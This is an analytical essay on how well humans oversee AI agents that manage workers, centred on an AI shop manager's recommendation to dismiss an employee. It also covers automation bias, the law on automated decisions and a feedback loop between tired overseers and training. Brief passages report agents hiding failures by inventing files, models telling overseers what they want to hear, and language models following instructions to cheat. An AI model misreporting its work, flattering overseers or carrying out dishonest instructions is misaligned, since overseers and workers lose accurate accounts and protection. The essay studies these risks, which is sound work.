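The researchers based the moderate bias on tests of real language models, and participants' choices showed almost exactly the same bias. Even among people who rated the recommendations as low quality, the chance of choosing mostly White candidates fell by about 45 percentage points when the AI recommended only non-White candidates.

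The experiment probably overstates how careless a professional would be. In 345 of 2,300 trials, which the researchers later excluded, participants chose the unqualified candidate, so some of them can't have read the CVs closely. The other four CVs were about equally good, so following the AI was a reasonable way to break a tie, and no single choice among them was clearly wrong. The bias appears only when someone adds up many choices, which an overseer who approves one hire at a time never does.

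Professionals behaved differently in a larger experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They asked 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The applicants had done a sums test or played a money-lending game, and participants earned more if they picked someone who had done well. One group decided alone, a second received advice from a model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third received advice from a model that used both and strongly favoured men.

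The professionals mostly ignored the advice. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, though following the AI would have earned most of them more. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. But the discriminatory advice still affected people's choices. People deciding alone slightly favoured women, while those advised by the discriminatory model favoured men. An owner therefore can't assume that an overseer who often overrules an agent is catching its errors.

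These experiments tested how people respond to a recommendation. *What is Human in Judgment?* could not measure errors of omission, because participants had no chance to correct anything before the advice appeared. The research is therefore weakest on a kind of error that matters a great deal in a shop, such as the agent failing to issue a warning.

### Watching for something rare

In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move round a dial in regular steps for two hours. Now and then it jumped twice the usual distance, and they had to press a key. They missed more of these jumps after the first half-hour, though the task had not become harder.

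Rare errors are especially easy to miss. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff search bags. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. After many images without a tool, people stop searching sooner.

A more reliable agent can therefore be harder to oversee, as Passi and Singh (2026) also point out in *The Oversight Fallacy*. Workers are still much better off with the reliable agent, even though the overseer catches a smaller share of its errors. If Wolfe's rates applied to 1,000 decisions, an overseer would miss 35 of a terrible agent's 500 errors (7%) and three of a good agent's ten (30%).

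An article in The Parliament Magazine describes an accident in the United States in which a car had driven itself for just under 20 minutes, long enough for its operator to stop supervising it. The comparison is loose, because a driver has seconds to react and a shop's overseer usually has hours. But the overseer has to stay alert for months, during which strange behaviour can come to look normal. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) identifies monitoring as the part of supervision that people find hardest to keep doing well, partly for this reason. A reader of the log might have questioned Luna's first "no worries" in reply to a long delay, but by the fifteenth it would have seemed to be Luna's usual way of talking.

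### Two hundred decisions and one hour

Suppose an AI manager runs several shops and makes 200 decisions a day about staff, two of them wrong. If its overseer has one hour to review them all, they can spend 18 seconds on each, which is enough to read about 70 words. In that time the overseer can read a short summary of the decision, but not the messages, rota or clock-in records behind it.

The overseer could instead pick 20 decisions at random, a 10 per cent sample, and spend three minutes on each. The chance that the sample contains neither of the wrong decisions is (180 × 179) ÷ (200 × 199), or about 81 per cent. The chance that it contains exactly one is about 18 per cent, and the chance that it contains both is about 1 per cent. So even a perfectly careful overseer would find nothing wrong on about four days out of five.

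Sampling is also a poor way to stop errors. The sample includes an average of 0.2 wrong decisions a day, so if three minutes' reading catches 80 per cent of them, the overseer stops 0.16 a day. An overseer who skims all the decisions sees both of the day's wrong decisions, and stops more errors than by sampling if they catch more than 8 per cent of them.

But a sample is a good way to measure how often the agent makes errors. Over 20 working days, the overseer would read 400 decisions carefully and find about three of the four errors among them. The chance that the samples contain no errors is about 1.5 per cent. By then the agent would have made 40 wrong decisions, about 36 of them outside the samples.

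Three minutes might not be enough to check an answer anyway. Passi and Singh describe a study in which five cooperating agents had to work out which two American cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words. Reading them at 240 words a minute takes half an hour, so an overseer with one hour could check two such answers.

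It is less certain that more time reduces automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with AI, describes earlier findings on time pressure as mixed and suggests that its effect depends on the task. There is better evidence that effort matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. Many review screens make rejecting a suggestion more work than approving it. If approving a rota takes one click and rejecting it means writing a reason and finding someone else for Saturday, a busy overseer will tend to approve it.

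Baum and colleagues see a structural trade-off between checking every action and finding harm too late. They propose that overseers also set rules before the agent acts. The overseer with 200 decisions to read would then have fewer that need judgement.

### Explanations that persuade without informing

Explanations can make people rely on a system more even when it is wrong. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce this over-reliance when checking the system's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. If an agent recommends a warning because a worker was late on 9, 14 and 22 April, the overseer can check those dates in the clock-in records. If the agent's reason is that the worker "lacks commitment", it sounds like a judgement by someone who knows the worker, but the overseer would need to know the worker to check it.

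Honest explanations can also fail to stop people from following a biased AI. Gaudeul and colleagues showed participants how the AI graded each characteristic, including, in one example, two plus signs for a man and two minus signs for a woman. They also warned participants that relying on the discriminatory model could lead them to discriminate. Despite seeing this, participants still shifted their choices in the direction of the AI's bias.

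A language model's stated reasons for a decision may not match what produced it. Passi and Singh therefore consider the agent's own account a poor substitute for reliable records. People also often judge the account by its style. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites studies in which users took fluent writing or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy, and experienced programmers assumed that an agent would do what its plan described.

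### Losing the skill to judge

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation. The more work a machine takes over, the less practice its operators get, yet they must step in when something unusual happens, which is when skill matters most.

Some of the best recent evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied bowel examinations that 19 experienced doctors did without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to help find growths. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before the AI arrived and in 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards. The researchers did not assign the examinations at random, so different patients or heavier workloads could explain part of the fall. It is still worrying that experienced people seemed to get worse within months.

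Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. This is weak evidence about oversight, because writing an essay and checking a rota are different tasks. Their concern about beginners is more convincing. Someone who has always let an agent draw up the rota may never learn what a good one looks like, and so could not oversee the agent later.

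An overseer may also lack local knowledge. Someone who has worked in a shop knows that a new assistant shouldn't be alone on the day of a street fair, or that two particular colleagues can't share a shift, so they quickly spot these mistakes in a rota. An overseer chosen for technical skill might read the same rota for ten minutes and miss them.

### A feedback loop between tired overseers and training

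In an August 2026 review of existing research that reports no new data, Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They say agents ask for so many approvals and produce so much text that people stop looking closely. People then lose the habit of questioning the agent, and the agent may learn from their approvals.

Developers often train models on human feedback and judge deployed agents partly by how many tasks they complete and how often users disapprove. Suppose an alert overseer approves 85 per cent of an agent's good decisions and 20 per cent of its bad ones. Making a good decision then raises the agent's chance of approval by 65 percentage points. A tired overseer approves 88 per cent of the good decisions and 80 per cent of the bad ones, a difference of only eight points. If a confident, easily skimmed summary adds ten points with either overseer, an agent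 trained on the tired overseer's approvals is rewarded more for writing such a summary than for making a good decision.

Training on overseers' approvals would then favour smoother summaries and fewer pauses for questions, both of which would make the next overseer less attentive. It could also favour hiding problems. Mitchell and colleagues cite work in which agents covered up failures by inventing files or giving unsupported results. This could get worse even if no agent planned to deceive anyone, because training rewards any kind of failure that overseers regularly approve without noticing.

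No one seems to have observed the whole loop, which depends on developers training agents on overseers' approvals without checking whether they were deserved. The closest known case is probably the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew, but the users whose ratings helped shape it were judging chat replies, not supervising an agent, and OpenAI noticed the problem within days. A slower change in how an agent writes its summaries might be harder to spot.

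Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for people to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan. This difference is a good reason to expect slower adaptation, but it doesn't rule adaptation out. They partly accept the objection that better tools will solve the problem. Better records would help, but changing the screen design can't give overseers more time or stop them getting tired. Some people also expect better-aligned models to make vigilant oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this depends on future advances, and that training models on people's preferences won't achieve it if people prefer answers that make them less sceptical.

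### Auditing, monitoring and steering in a biology laboratory

Passi and Singh's July 2026 report for the research institute Data & Society draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. The laboratory's team gives coding agents ordinary research tasks and checks whether the agents do them acceptably. Passi also co-wrote the paper on the feedback loop, so the two works are not fully independent.

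The report divides oversight into auditing the agent's work after it has finished, monitoring it while it works, and steering it by setting limits and instructions beforehand. Passi and Singh argue that all three require people to know what the system can do, see what it is doing, control it and intervene in time. They found that builders concentrate on intervention. A pause button is easy to add, but it doesn't help overseers who can't tell when to press it.

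An agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent the group. That fly happened to be typical, so the answer fell within the accepted range, and the team found the mistake only by auditing the steps. An AI manager could similarly arrive at a fair wage by comparing a worker with just one colleague. An overseer who checked only the wage would approve it, and the same method could produce an unfair wage next time.

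The lead researcher monitored the analysis with a simple plot of a fly's front legs. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so he could see at a glance if it had gone badly wrong. But if the agent moved data between two programming languages that number frames differently, each label could shift by one frame while the plot still looked plausible. A shop could use a chart of scheduled and worked hours in the same way. The chart would show an unstaffed morning, but not a shift that the agent had forced on someone, because the hours would match.

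Steering an agent involves choosing how much to tell it. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with a brief prompt, but a detailed prompt cost more to run because it was longer. To write detailed instructions, someone also has to foresee what will go wrong. A shop owner can tell an agent never to approve leave that would close the shop, but will probably think of that rule only after it has happened.

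The fieldwork supports the account of auditing better than the account of monitoring, because the team examined most runs afterwards instead of watching agents continuously. The scientists also had advantages that an overseer of an AI manager lacks. They chose the tasks, knew roughly what a good answer looked like and could run the agent again, whereas an overseer cannot rerun a worker's month to see whether a different rota would have been kinder.

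### What is different about managing people

Harm to a worker may leave no trace in the agent's log. If a rota leaves someone alone in a shop from ten to six, she may skip lunch because she can't close the shop, but the log shows a fully staffed day. If a worker has become afraid to ask for time off, the log shows only that she made no requests.

The facts that would settle a case are often on the shop floor. A clock-in record can show that a worker was 40 minutes late, but not that a delivery van had blocked the door or that she had stayed late the night before to mop up a leak. A camera might have recorded the van, but someone has to think to check the footage, and the agent may have no reason to.

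The overseer may also be reading only one side of a dispute. Suppose a worker says the agent told her on the phone that she could leave at four, but the agent has noted that she left early without permission. In a dispute with a human manager, a personnel officer would normally hear both people. An overseer who asks the AI manager for a summary gets one party's account, with the messages that party chose to include. Even an agent that isn't trying to protect itself will leave out the permission it gave if it never saved a record of it. The gaps in Luna's attendance records favoured the late worker, but an agent's records could just as easily omit something in a worker's defence.

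Even with all the facts, an overseer may have no clear standard for a correct decision. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that in hiring, it is hard to prove that an AI's advice swayed the reviewer if nobody can establish what the fair outcome would have been. Similarly, two sensible managers can disagree about whether a late worker deserves another chance, so an overseer who simply accepts the agent's view can defend the result.

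### Green's argument that oversight can protect a bad system

In a 2022 paper, Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He found that they generally expected people to do things that the evidence suggests people can't do reliably, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. He argued that such policies can make matters worse by legitimising flawed systems. An agency can answer criticism of an algorithm by pointing to the person who reviews its output, without having to show that the algorithm is good enough or that the reviewer catches its mistakes.

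Green wrote about governments, but a business could do the same. An owner whose AI manager makes poor decisions about staff could assure people that a human approves each dismissal. That assurance wouldn't show how often the human disagrees with the agent, and reviewing dismissals wouldn't help a worker whose hours the agent had cut to almost nothing.

Green's argument is a strong reason not to treat a reviewer as proof that a system is safe, but a weaker reason to have no reviewer. Andon Labs can overrule Luna and guarantees its workers' pay, and the workers would be worse off if Luna had the final word. Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using the algorithm and provide evidence that its planned oversight works before it relies on either.

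### When human review does improve decisions

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that human recruiters on a real recruitment platform produced lists of candidates that were fairer with respect to gender than those produced by AI matching alone. The more the recruiters deliberated, the fairer their lists were. But these recruiters searched a database themselves, so the result doesn't show that they would have corrected a list produced by an AI.

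Expertise and a stake in the result also seem to help reviewers catch errors. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four had tested experts on tasks that matched their own work. Of the nine, five had used online workers who had no stake in the task and good reason to finish quickly, while the three that had experts do realistic work found much weaker bias. These groups differed in expertise, motivation and task, so it is hard to tell which mattered most.

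This may help explain why the professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' study did no better. They knew about hiring, but their task was to guess who would be good at sums, and they did not learn whether they had chosen correctly. In interviews afterwards, participants asked for feedback and clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI. They also tended to put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, which could make even a capable reviewer unwilling to object.

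Reviewers are therefore more likely to catch errors when they know the work, have time to deliberate, can check the answer easily and have a reason to care whether it is right. An experienced shop manager who reviews a proposed dismissal with the clock-in records and the worker's account could meet all of these conditions. The same manager would be much less likely to meet them with 200 summaries to review and an hour before closing. Asking reviewers to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*.

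## Who answers for a decision made between an agent and its reviewers

The people who reviewed the dismissal at Andon Market had most of what a good reviewer needs: a single case to consider, access to the records and some direct knowledge of the worker. But they had also steered Luna, the shop's AI manager, towards the recommendation they then reviewed, so it is hard to tell how much of the decision was Luna's.

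### From the handbook to the dismissal

Mint reports that Luna wrote the employee handbook after someone asked whether the shop had basic workplace rules. The handbook's attendance policy provided for a written warning after three unexcused late arrivals and allowed reduced hours or dismissal if the lateness continued.

One worker was then late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna at first excused every late arrival and lost track of the handbook. The worker also bought snacks with the company card, ignored instructions and left the shop floor without permission, according to TechFeed.

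People at Andon Labs eventually took up the matter. They told Luna to search its memory for the handbook and, according to TechFeed, for grounds for dismissal. If so, they raised dismissal before Luna gave any opinion. Luna still proposed only a documented verbal warning about punctuality and accurate clocking in and out, because it had no earlier formal step on file. This was milder than the written warning its own policy allowed after three late arrivals.

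A member of the lab's staff then told Luna that several formal conversations had already taken place, and asked it to consider whether the worker was the right fit. Luna went through the full record again and recommended dismissing the worker, citing the lateness, breaches of the spending rules, ignored instructions and general unreliability. It also offered an alternative, a final written warning with a two-week improvement plan. People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and dismissed the worker.

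### Where the reports conflict

The recommendation very likely came from Claude Opus 4.8, the model Andon Labs named in its announcement on X. NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* reproduces the post. Some press reports instead name Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Luna ran on when the shop opened.

Reports also disagree on whether the worker had received any warnings. Business2Community's *AI-Informed Dismissal* says that Luna issued warnings and additional training for months. But Luna's message to the lab, as quoted by Mint, mentions "no prior formal step on file". TechFeed reports that the earlier conversations included a written warning. These accounts are mostly consistent if people at the lab warned the worker and nobody added the warning to Luna's files.

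If so, the worker had two bosses who disagreed. Luna, the AI manager, was replying "no problem at all" to messages about lateness, while the lab had issued a written warning. The worker could reasonably have wondered which to believe. The lab had also not given Luna the warning, which was the most important document in the case.

The figures for lateness measure different things. The worker was late 17 times. Luna formally recorded six of those and let the other 11 pass. Some articles give a figure of 27, which counts late arrivals that drew no warning. TechFeed gives it as a combined total for Luna and Mona, the agent at the Stockholm café, but Entrepreneur attributes all 27 to the San Francisco shop.

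### Who decided at each step

| Step | What Luna did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the rules | Wrote the handbook | Asked whether the shop had rules |
| Responding to each late arrival | Excused it | Let Luna handle it, at least at first |
| Warning the worker | Nothing on file | Held formal conversations |
| Reopening the matter | Searched its memory when told to | Told Luna to look for the handbook |
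| First recommendation | Proposed a verbal warning | Did not accept it as the final answer |
| Second recommendation | Proposed dismissal, with an alternative | Supplied a new fact and a leading question |
| Dismissal | Advised telling the worker in a conversation | Approved the dismissal and carried it out |

A distinction by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole helps to interpret this sequence. Formal authority is the right to approve a decision, while real authority is effective control over it, which comes from taking the initiative and having the information. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to managers who approve an AI's work.

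Andon Labs had formal authority throughout. Luna had real authority over how to handle the late arrivals, because it received the workers' messages and answered them before anyone else did. By the time of the dismissal, the lab had real authority, because its staff had reopened the case and knew about the earlier warning. Luna had also given them an alternative, which they did not take. The months of leniency were therefore mostly Luna's decision, and the dismissal was mostly the staff's.

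The public description is nearly the reverse. The lab's post says that Luna "decided to part ways with an employee", and the title of Perrigo's article for TIME, *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (2026), credits the model with the firing. Business2Community more accurately calls the dismissal a human-steered process. Software had already dismissed people, especially temporary workers under algorithmic management, as the Russian magazine Profile (2026) points out in *ИИ-агент впервые уволил человека*, so the claim to be first holds only for a language model in the role of manager.

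### How a leading question returns the overseer's own view

Petersson acknowledged that the question about fit was leading. How much this matters depends on how often the agent would have given the same answer about a worker who deserved to stay.

Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that dismissal is right, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If the overseer asks a neutral question, the agent recommends dismissal in 80 per cent of the cases that deserve it and 20 per cent of those that don't. A recommendation to dismiss then multiplies the odds by 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, raising them to 6 to 1, so the overseer can be about 86 per cent sure that dismissal is right.

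If the overseer asks a leading question instead, the agent recommends dismissal in 95 per cent of the deserving cases and 90 per cent of the others. The odds now rise by a factor of only 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, so the overseer should be 61 per cent sure. But the two recommendations can be identical word for word. An overseer who treats the second as if it were the first will feel 86 per cent sure after learning almost nothing. (The percentages are invented.)

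If the file contains only Luna's recommendation and the lab's approval, anyone who reads it later will seem to see two separate judgements that agree. They would need the whole conversation to see that the lab had prompted Luna's recommendation.

Luna's proposal of a verbal warning was probably its more independent opinion, since it had not yet been asked about fit. It was also the less informed one, because Luna didn't know about the written warning. The staff member was right to supply that fact, but Luna had no way to check it. An agent with no record of a meeting has to take the overseer's word that it happened, so its recommendation can be no more reliable than what the overseer tells it. The formal conversations were also the worker's natural chance to explain the lateness, and Luna's files contained nothing from them.

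The public account also lacks the worker's side. Profile reports that TIME sought comment but received no reply, and that it withheld the worker's name by agreement with Andon Labs.

### The replay across seven models

Andon Labs gave the dismissal case to seven models, three times each. Four recommended dismissal in all three runs, according to TechFeed, and the more capable models did so more consistently. GPT-5.6 Terra never recommended it, and the lab has not explained why. The lab wrote on X that "most models would have done the same" as Luna, though four out of seven is a slim majority.

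Three runs per model is very few. A model that recommended dismissal only half the time would still recommend it in all three runs in one test out of eight. A model that refused only half the time would be just as likely to refuse all three times, as Terra did.

If the replays included the staff member's question, the lab in effect asked all seven models the same leading question, and their agreement is weak evidence about whether the worker deserved to be dismissed. It would be much better evidence if the models had read only the attendance record, the handbook and the earlier warning. The capable models' greater consistency is also ambiguous, because they may be better at applying a policy or better at working out what an overseer wants to hear.

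One result counts against the second explanation. After a user on X predicted that GPT-4o would not dismiss the worker, the lab tested it and found that it recommended dismissal in 20 per cent of runs. (Three runs can't produce that rate, so the lab must have done at least five.) If the models were agreeing with the overseer, GPT-4o, which is known for its sycophancy, should have been among the most likely to recommend dismissal. It may also be agreeable towards the absent worker, or it may be a weaker model that missed the hint.

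The hiring decision that followed also suggests that models don't simply mirror their overseers. When Andon Labs reminded the models how the dismissed worker had behaved, they changed course in 18 of 21 runs and advised checking the new applicant's references before hiring him. Luna couldn't reach any of the referees, but it gave the applicant a paid trial shift anyway and recommended him again, as did the models in 17 of the 21 replay runs. The models had adopted the overseers' procedure but ignored its result. The applicant was ruled out only when the lab required at least one successful reference check before hiring, so people decided that case as well.

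### Andon Labs' reply

The lab has defended the dismissal by saying that it was consistent with the shop's policy and that a human manager would probably have acted sooner. Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers* also reports both arguments. According to News Anyway, Petersson told Business Insider that the lab saw no need to step in because the firing was warranted. He added that the experiment had not shown the AI to be more ruthless than a person or worse for the employee.

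The first ground is fairly strong. The worker had passed the limit of three late arrivals many times over and had apparently received a written warning. But under the policy, lateness "could" lead to dismissal, so somebody still had to choose dismissal over reduced hours or another warning. The policy also counted only unexcused late arrivals, and the worker's manager had excused the worker's.

The second ground is plausible, but it concerns whether the result was fair, not who was responsible for it. A human manager who had dismissed the worker in May would have had to explain the decision and answer for it. Describing the lab as having seen no need to step in is also odd, because its staff did most of their intervening before they reviewed the result. They had told Luna where to look, supplied the missing fact and asked the question that led to the recommendation.

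Petersson does see a longer-term danger. Profile reports that he told TIME that if owners let increasingly ruthless models dismiss people, the result may be a future people don't want to live in.

### Diffusion of responsibility

Diffusion of responsibility means that each party's sense of duty weakens because several parties share a decision. Researchers have not yet tested it with AI managers. The classic experiments involved only people, and the more recent ones involved AI that works for people.

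In 1968, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk to one another over an intercom, then played a recording in which one speaker seemed to have a seizure. Among students who believed nobody else was listening, 85 per cent went for help before the seizure ended. The share fell to 62 per cent when they believed one other person could hear, and to 31 per cent with four others. Later research found a weaker effect when the danger was obvious, but a problem such as a worker being 20 minutes late is not an obvious danger.

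The same effect can make two reviewers worse than one. Suppose a careful reviewer working alone catches 80 per cent of bad decisions. If two reviewers each relax because the other is there and catch only 40 per cent each, together they catch 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 64 per cent, assuming they miss errors independently. This could happen with an AI manager and its overseer even if each acts reasonably. The agent might propose a doubtful dismissal because a person will check it, and the person might approve it because the agent has reviewed the records.

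Something like this appears in the language of the Andon Market case. Luna offered to "go further" if its overseers saw cause, and later described the separation as "already greenlit", which puts the decision with the lab. The lab wrote that Luna had decided, and that it only "needed a nudge from us", as quoted by Pirate Wires, which puts the decision with Luna. An agent's wording isn't evidence that it feels less responsible, or that it feels anything. But a worker who wanted to contest the dismissal would find that each party's account pointed to the other. (As the legal employer, Andon Labs would still be the one to approach.)

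### The moral crumple zone

Diffusion of responsibility makes people less careful before something goes wrong, but afterwards the blame often falls on one person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the human nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, despite having had little control over what happened, and this protects the system and the company behind it.

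One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room led the operators to believe it was closed. The light indicated only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Much of the early blame went to the operators. An overseer who reads "no issue" in an AI manager's log has a similar problem, because the entry records only the agent's conclusion about what happened in the shop.

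In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She was partly at fault, but the company had chosen to rely on one person staying alert through long stretches when nothing happened.

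The staff of Andon Labs don't fit Elish's description well. They built the system, could change any part of it and steered the decision themselves, so they had far more control than a plant operator. If anything took the blame at Andon Market, it was Luna, whose name appeared in the headlines about a decision that people had largely made. An AI agent is convenient to blame because it loses nothing by it.

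Elish's idea applies better to a larger business that buys its AI manager from a supplier. A shift supervisor there might have to approve 40 of the AI's decisions a day, without the authority to change its instructions or the time to read its records. If one of those decisions turns out to be an unlawful dismissal, the supervisor's name is on the approval. Workers can end up in the same position. The Andon Market employee who couldn't sell two mugs while Luna was offline had to answer to customers for a failure they had no power to fix.

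### Calling an agent an employee

Wiles and colleagues tested whether the name people give an AI system changes how carefully they check its work. Their study is almost certainly the Boston Consulting Group research that Fortune reported, so the press reports are not separate confirmation. Three of the four authors work at the firm's research institute, and the survey figures match the rounded ones given earlier (1,261 managers, 23 per cent of whom had AI agents on an organisation or workflow chart).

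In the experiment, 813 managers in human resources and finance had 20 minutes to review up to five documents that contained deliberate errors. One group read that the documents came from an AI tool, another that they came from an AI employee called ALEX-3, and the third that they came from a human employee called Alex. The documents were the same in all three groups.

Across the whole sample, the label made no statistically significant difference to any main outcome. Effects appeared only among managers whose organisations already had AI agents on their org charts.

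| Outcome for those managers | "AI tool" | Change with "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of review (0 to 1) | 0.44 | down about 0.07 |
| Asked for further review at a possible cost | 50% | up about 22 points |
| Share of responsibility they took themselves | 51% | down about 9 points |
| Share they gave to the AI system | 19% | up about 8 points |

The accuracy score combines the share of real errors that a manager caught with the share of flagged passages that were errors, and both fell. One manager, interviewed separately about who is at fault when an AI makes a mistake, said "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology". Wiles and colleagues call this an accountability wedge, because people assign responsibility to a system that nobody can discipline or sue.

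The extra requests for review were partly sensible, even if they look like attempts to avoid responsibility. Managers who asked for review earned a reward if they had caught less than half of the errors and paid a penalty if they had caught most of them. People who had checked less carefully were therefore more often right to ask. When further review was free, 98 per cent of the comparison group asked for it, which suggests that people will send almost every decision for a second opinion if doing so is free.

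These results need caution. The paper is a preliminary draft, and if 23 per cent of the 813 managers came from organisations with AI on the chart, there were only about 60 of them under each label. With groups that small, the true rise in requests for review could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 40 points. The descriptions also differed in more than the label. Managers read that they had "recently started using" the AI tool, whereas ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months, and people may check a familiar assistant less. Familiarity probably isn't the whole explanation, because the human Alex had also been there for six months without a comparable fall in accuracy.

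ALEX-3 worked for the managers and managed nobody. The finding is therefore relevant to an AI manager's overseers, who also review the work of an AI that reports to them, and not to the workers it manages. Luna has a name, a job and a "Board", so if the result holds, its overseers may feel less responsible for its decisions than they would for a scheduling program's output.

### Setting a goal instead of giving an order

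Owners can also distance themselves from a decision before the agent makes it. Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Nature, 2025), which reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants.

In the main task, participants reported the result of a die roll and earned more for higher numbers, so they could gain by lying. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the number themselves. When they had to give a machine explicit rules for what to report, about 75 per cent were honest. When they only had to set the machine's goal, on a dial from maximum accuracy to maximum profit, and left it to determine what to report, only 12 to 16 per cent were honest.

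In other studies in the paper, people wrote instructions in ordinary language for either another person or a language model to carry out. People did not consistently request more cheating from models than from humans. But when the instructions called for full cheating, human agents complied in roughly 25 to 40 per cent of cases and the models in roughly 60 to 95 per cent. Explicitly forbidding the specific form of cheating reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, so rates for current models may be quite different.

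These machines, too, worked for people and managed no one. An owner who tells an AI manager to cut labour costs by 10 per cent is in a similar position. The owner might never order a human manager to cut minutes from people's breaks, and has not ordered the agent to do it either. A human manager who thought of it might refuse, or ask whether the owner really meant it. The comparison is limited because participants who lied about a die roll took money only from the researchers. Someone who knows the workers whose breaks would shrink may be more reluctant to give such an instruction.

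## What the law counts as real human oversight of decisions about workers

An owner who leaves a dismissal to an agent is still legally responsible for it, because an AI agent can't be an employer. The law is less settled on how much a person must do before a decision about a worker counts as a human one. The European Union, the United Kingdom and California set different standards for this, and lawmakers wrote most of the rules with scoring software in mind.

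### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. A dismissal clearly has such an effect. An employer may still automate such a decision if a contract with the worker makes this necessary, a law authorises it or the worker explicitly consents. An employer that relies on the contract or on consent must let the worker reach a human, give their side and contest the decision. Employers can rarely rely on consent, because regulators doubt that workers can freely refuse their employer.

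Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities revised in 2018, employers can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by paying someone just to click "approve". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Routinely applying the machine's result without influencing it doesn't count as human oversight.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (2025), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions. That is a higher standard, because a reviewer can read every record carefully without improving any decisions. But this is a working definition in a guidance document, which courts don't have to follow.

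### The Uber and SCHUFA judgments

Uber deactivated the accounts of several drivers in Britain and Portugal after its software flagged possible fraud. The company said that a specialist team had reviewed the cases, and in 2021 a Dutch district court accepted this. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed, finding that the human review was little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown that the reviewers were qualified or had influenced the outcome, and nobody had heard from the drivers before the decisions were made.

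The employer therefore has to show what its reviewers did, not just that it has a review team. The court ordered Uber to explain the automated decisions. Later in 2023, a Dutch court ordered the company to pay €584,000 because it had not properly explained the decisions for two of the drivers.

In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. If the court had agreed, neither company would have had to explain the refusal, because SCHUFA would have decided nothing and the bank would not have known how the score worked.

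Because employment is also a contract, the same reasoning could apply to a business that buys an AI manager and approves nearly all of its recommendations. The recommendation itself might then legally count as the decision, and the supplier might share the legal duties. The court didn't set a percentage for "strongly". A high rate of agreement shouldn't be enough by itself, because a reviewer who checks each case independently will also agree often with a good agent.

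In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the same court considered what explanation a person can demand after an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that the explanation could show how different personal data would have changed the result.

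That suggestion suits AI managers well, because an owner who can't trust the agent's stated reasons can still rerun a dismissal case with three late arrivals instead of nine and report whether the recommendation changes.

Regulators have also acted without waiting for a court. In 2024, Italy's data protection authority fined the delivery company Foodinho €5 million, partly because riders lacked proper human review of automated decisions about them.

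### The AI Act

The GDPR protects a person during or after a decision, while the EU's AI Act also regulates the system and the people around it. The Act classifies AI as high-risk when it is intended to recruit people, decide on promotion or dismissal, allocate tasks according to behaviour or personal traits, or monitor and evaluate workers.

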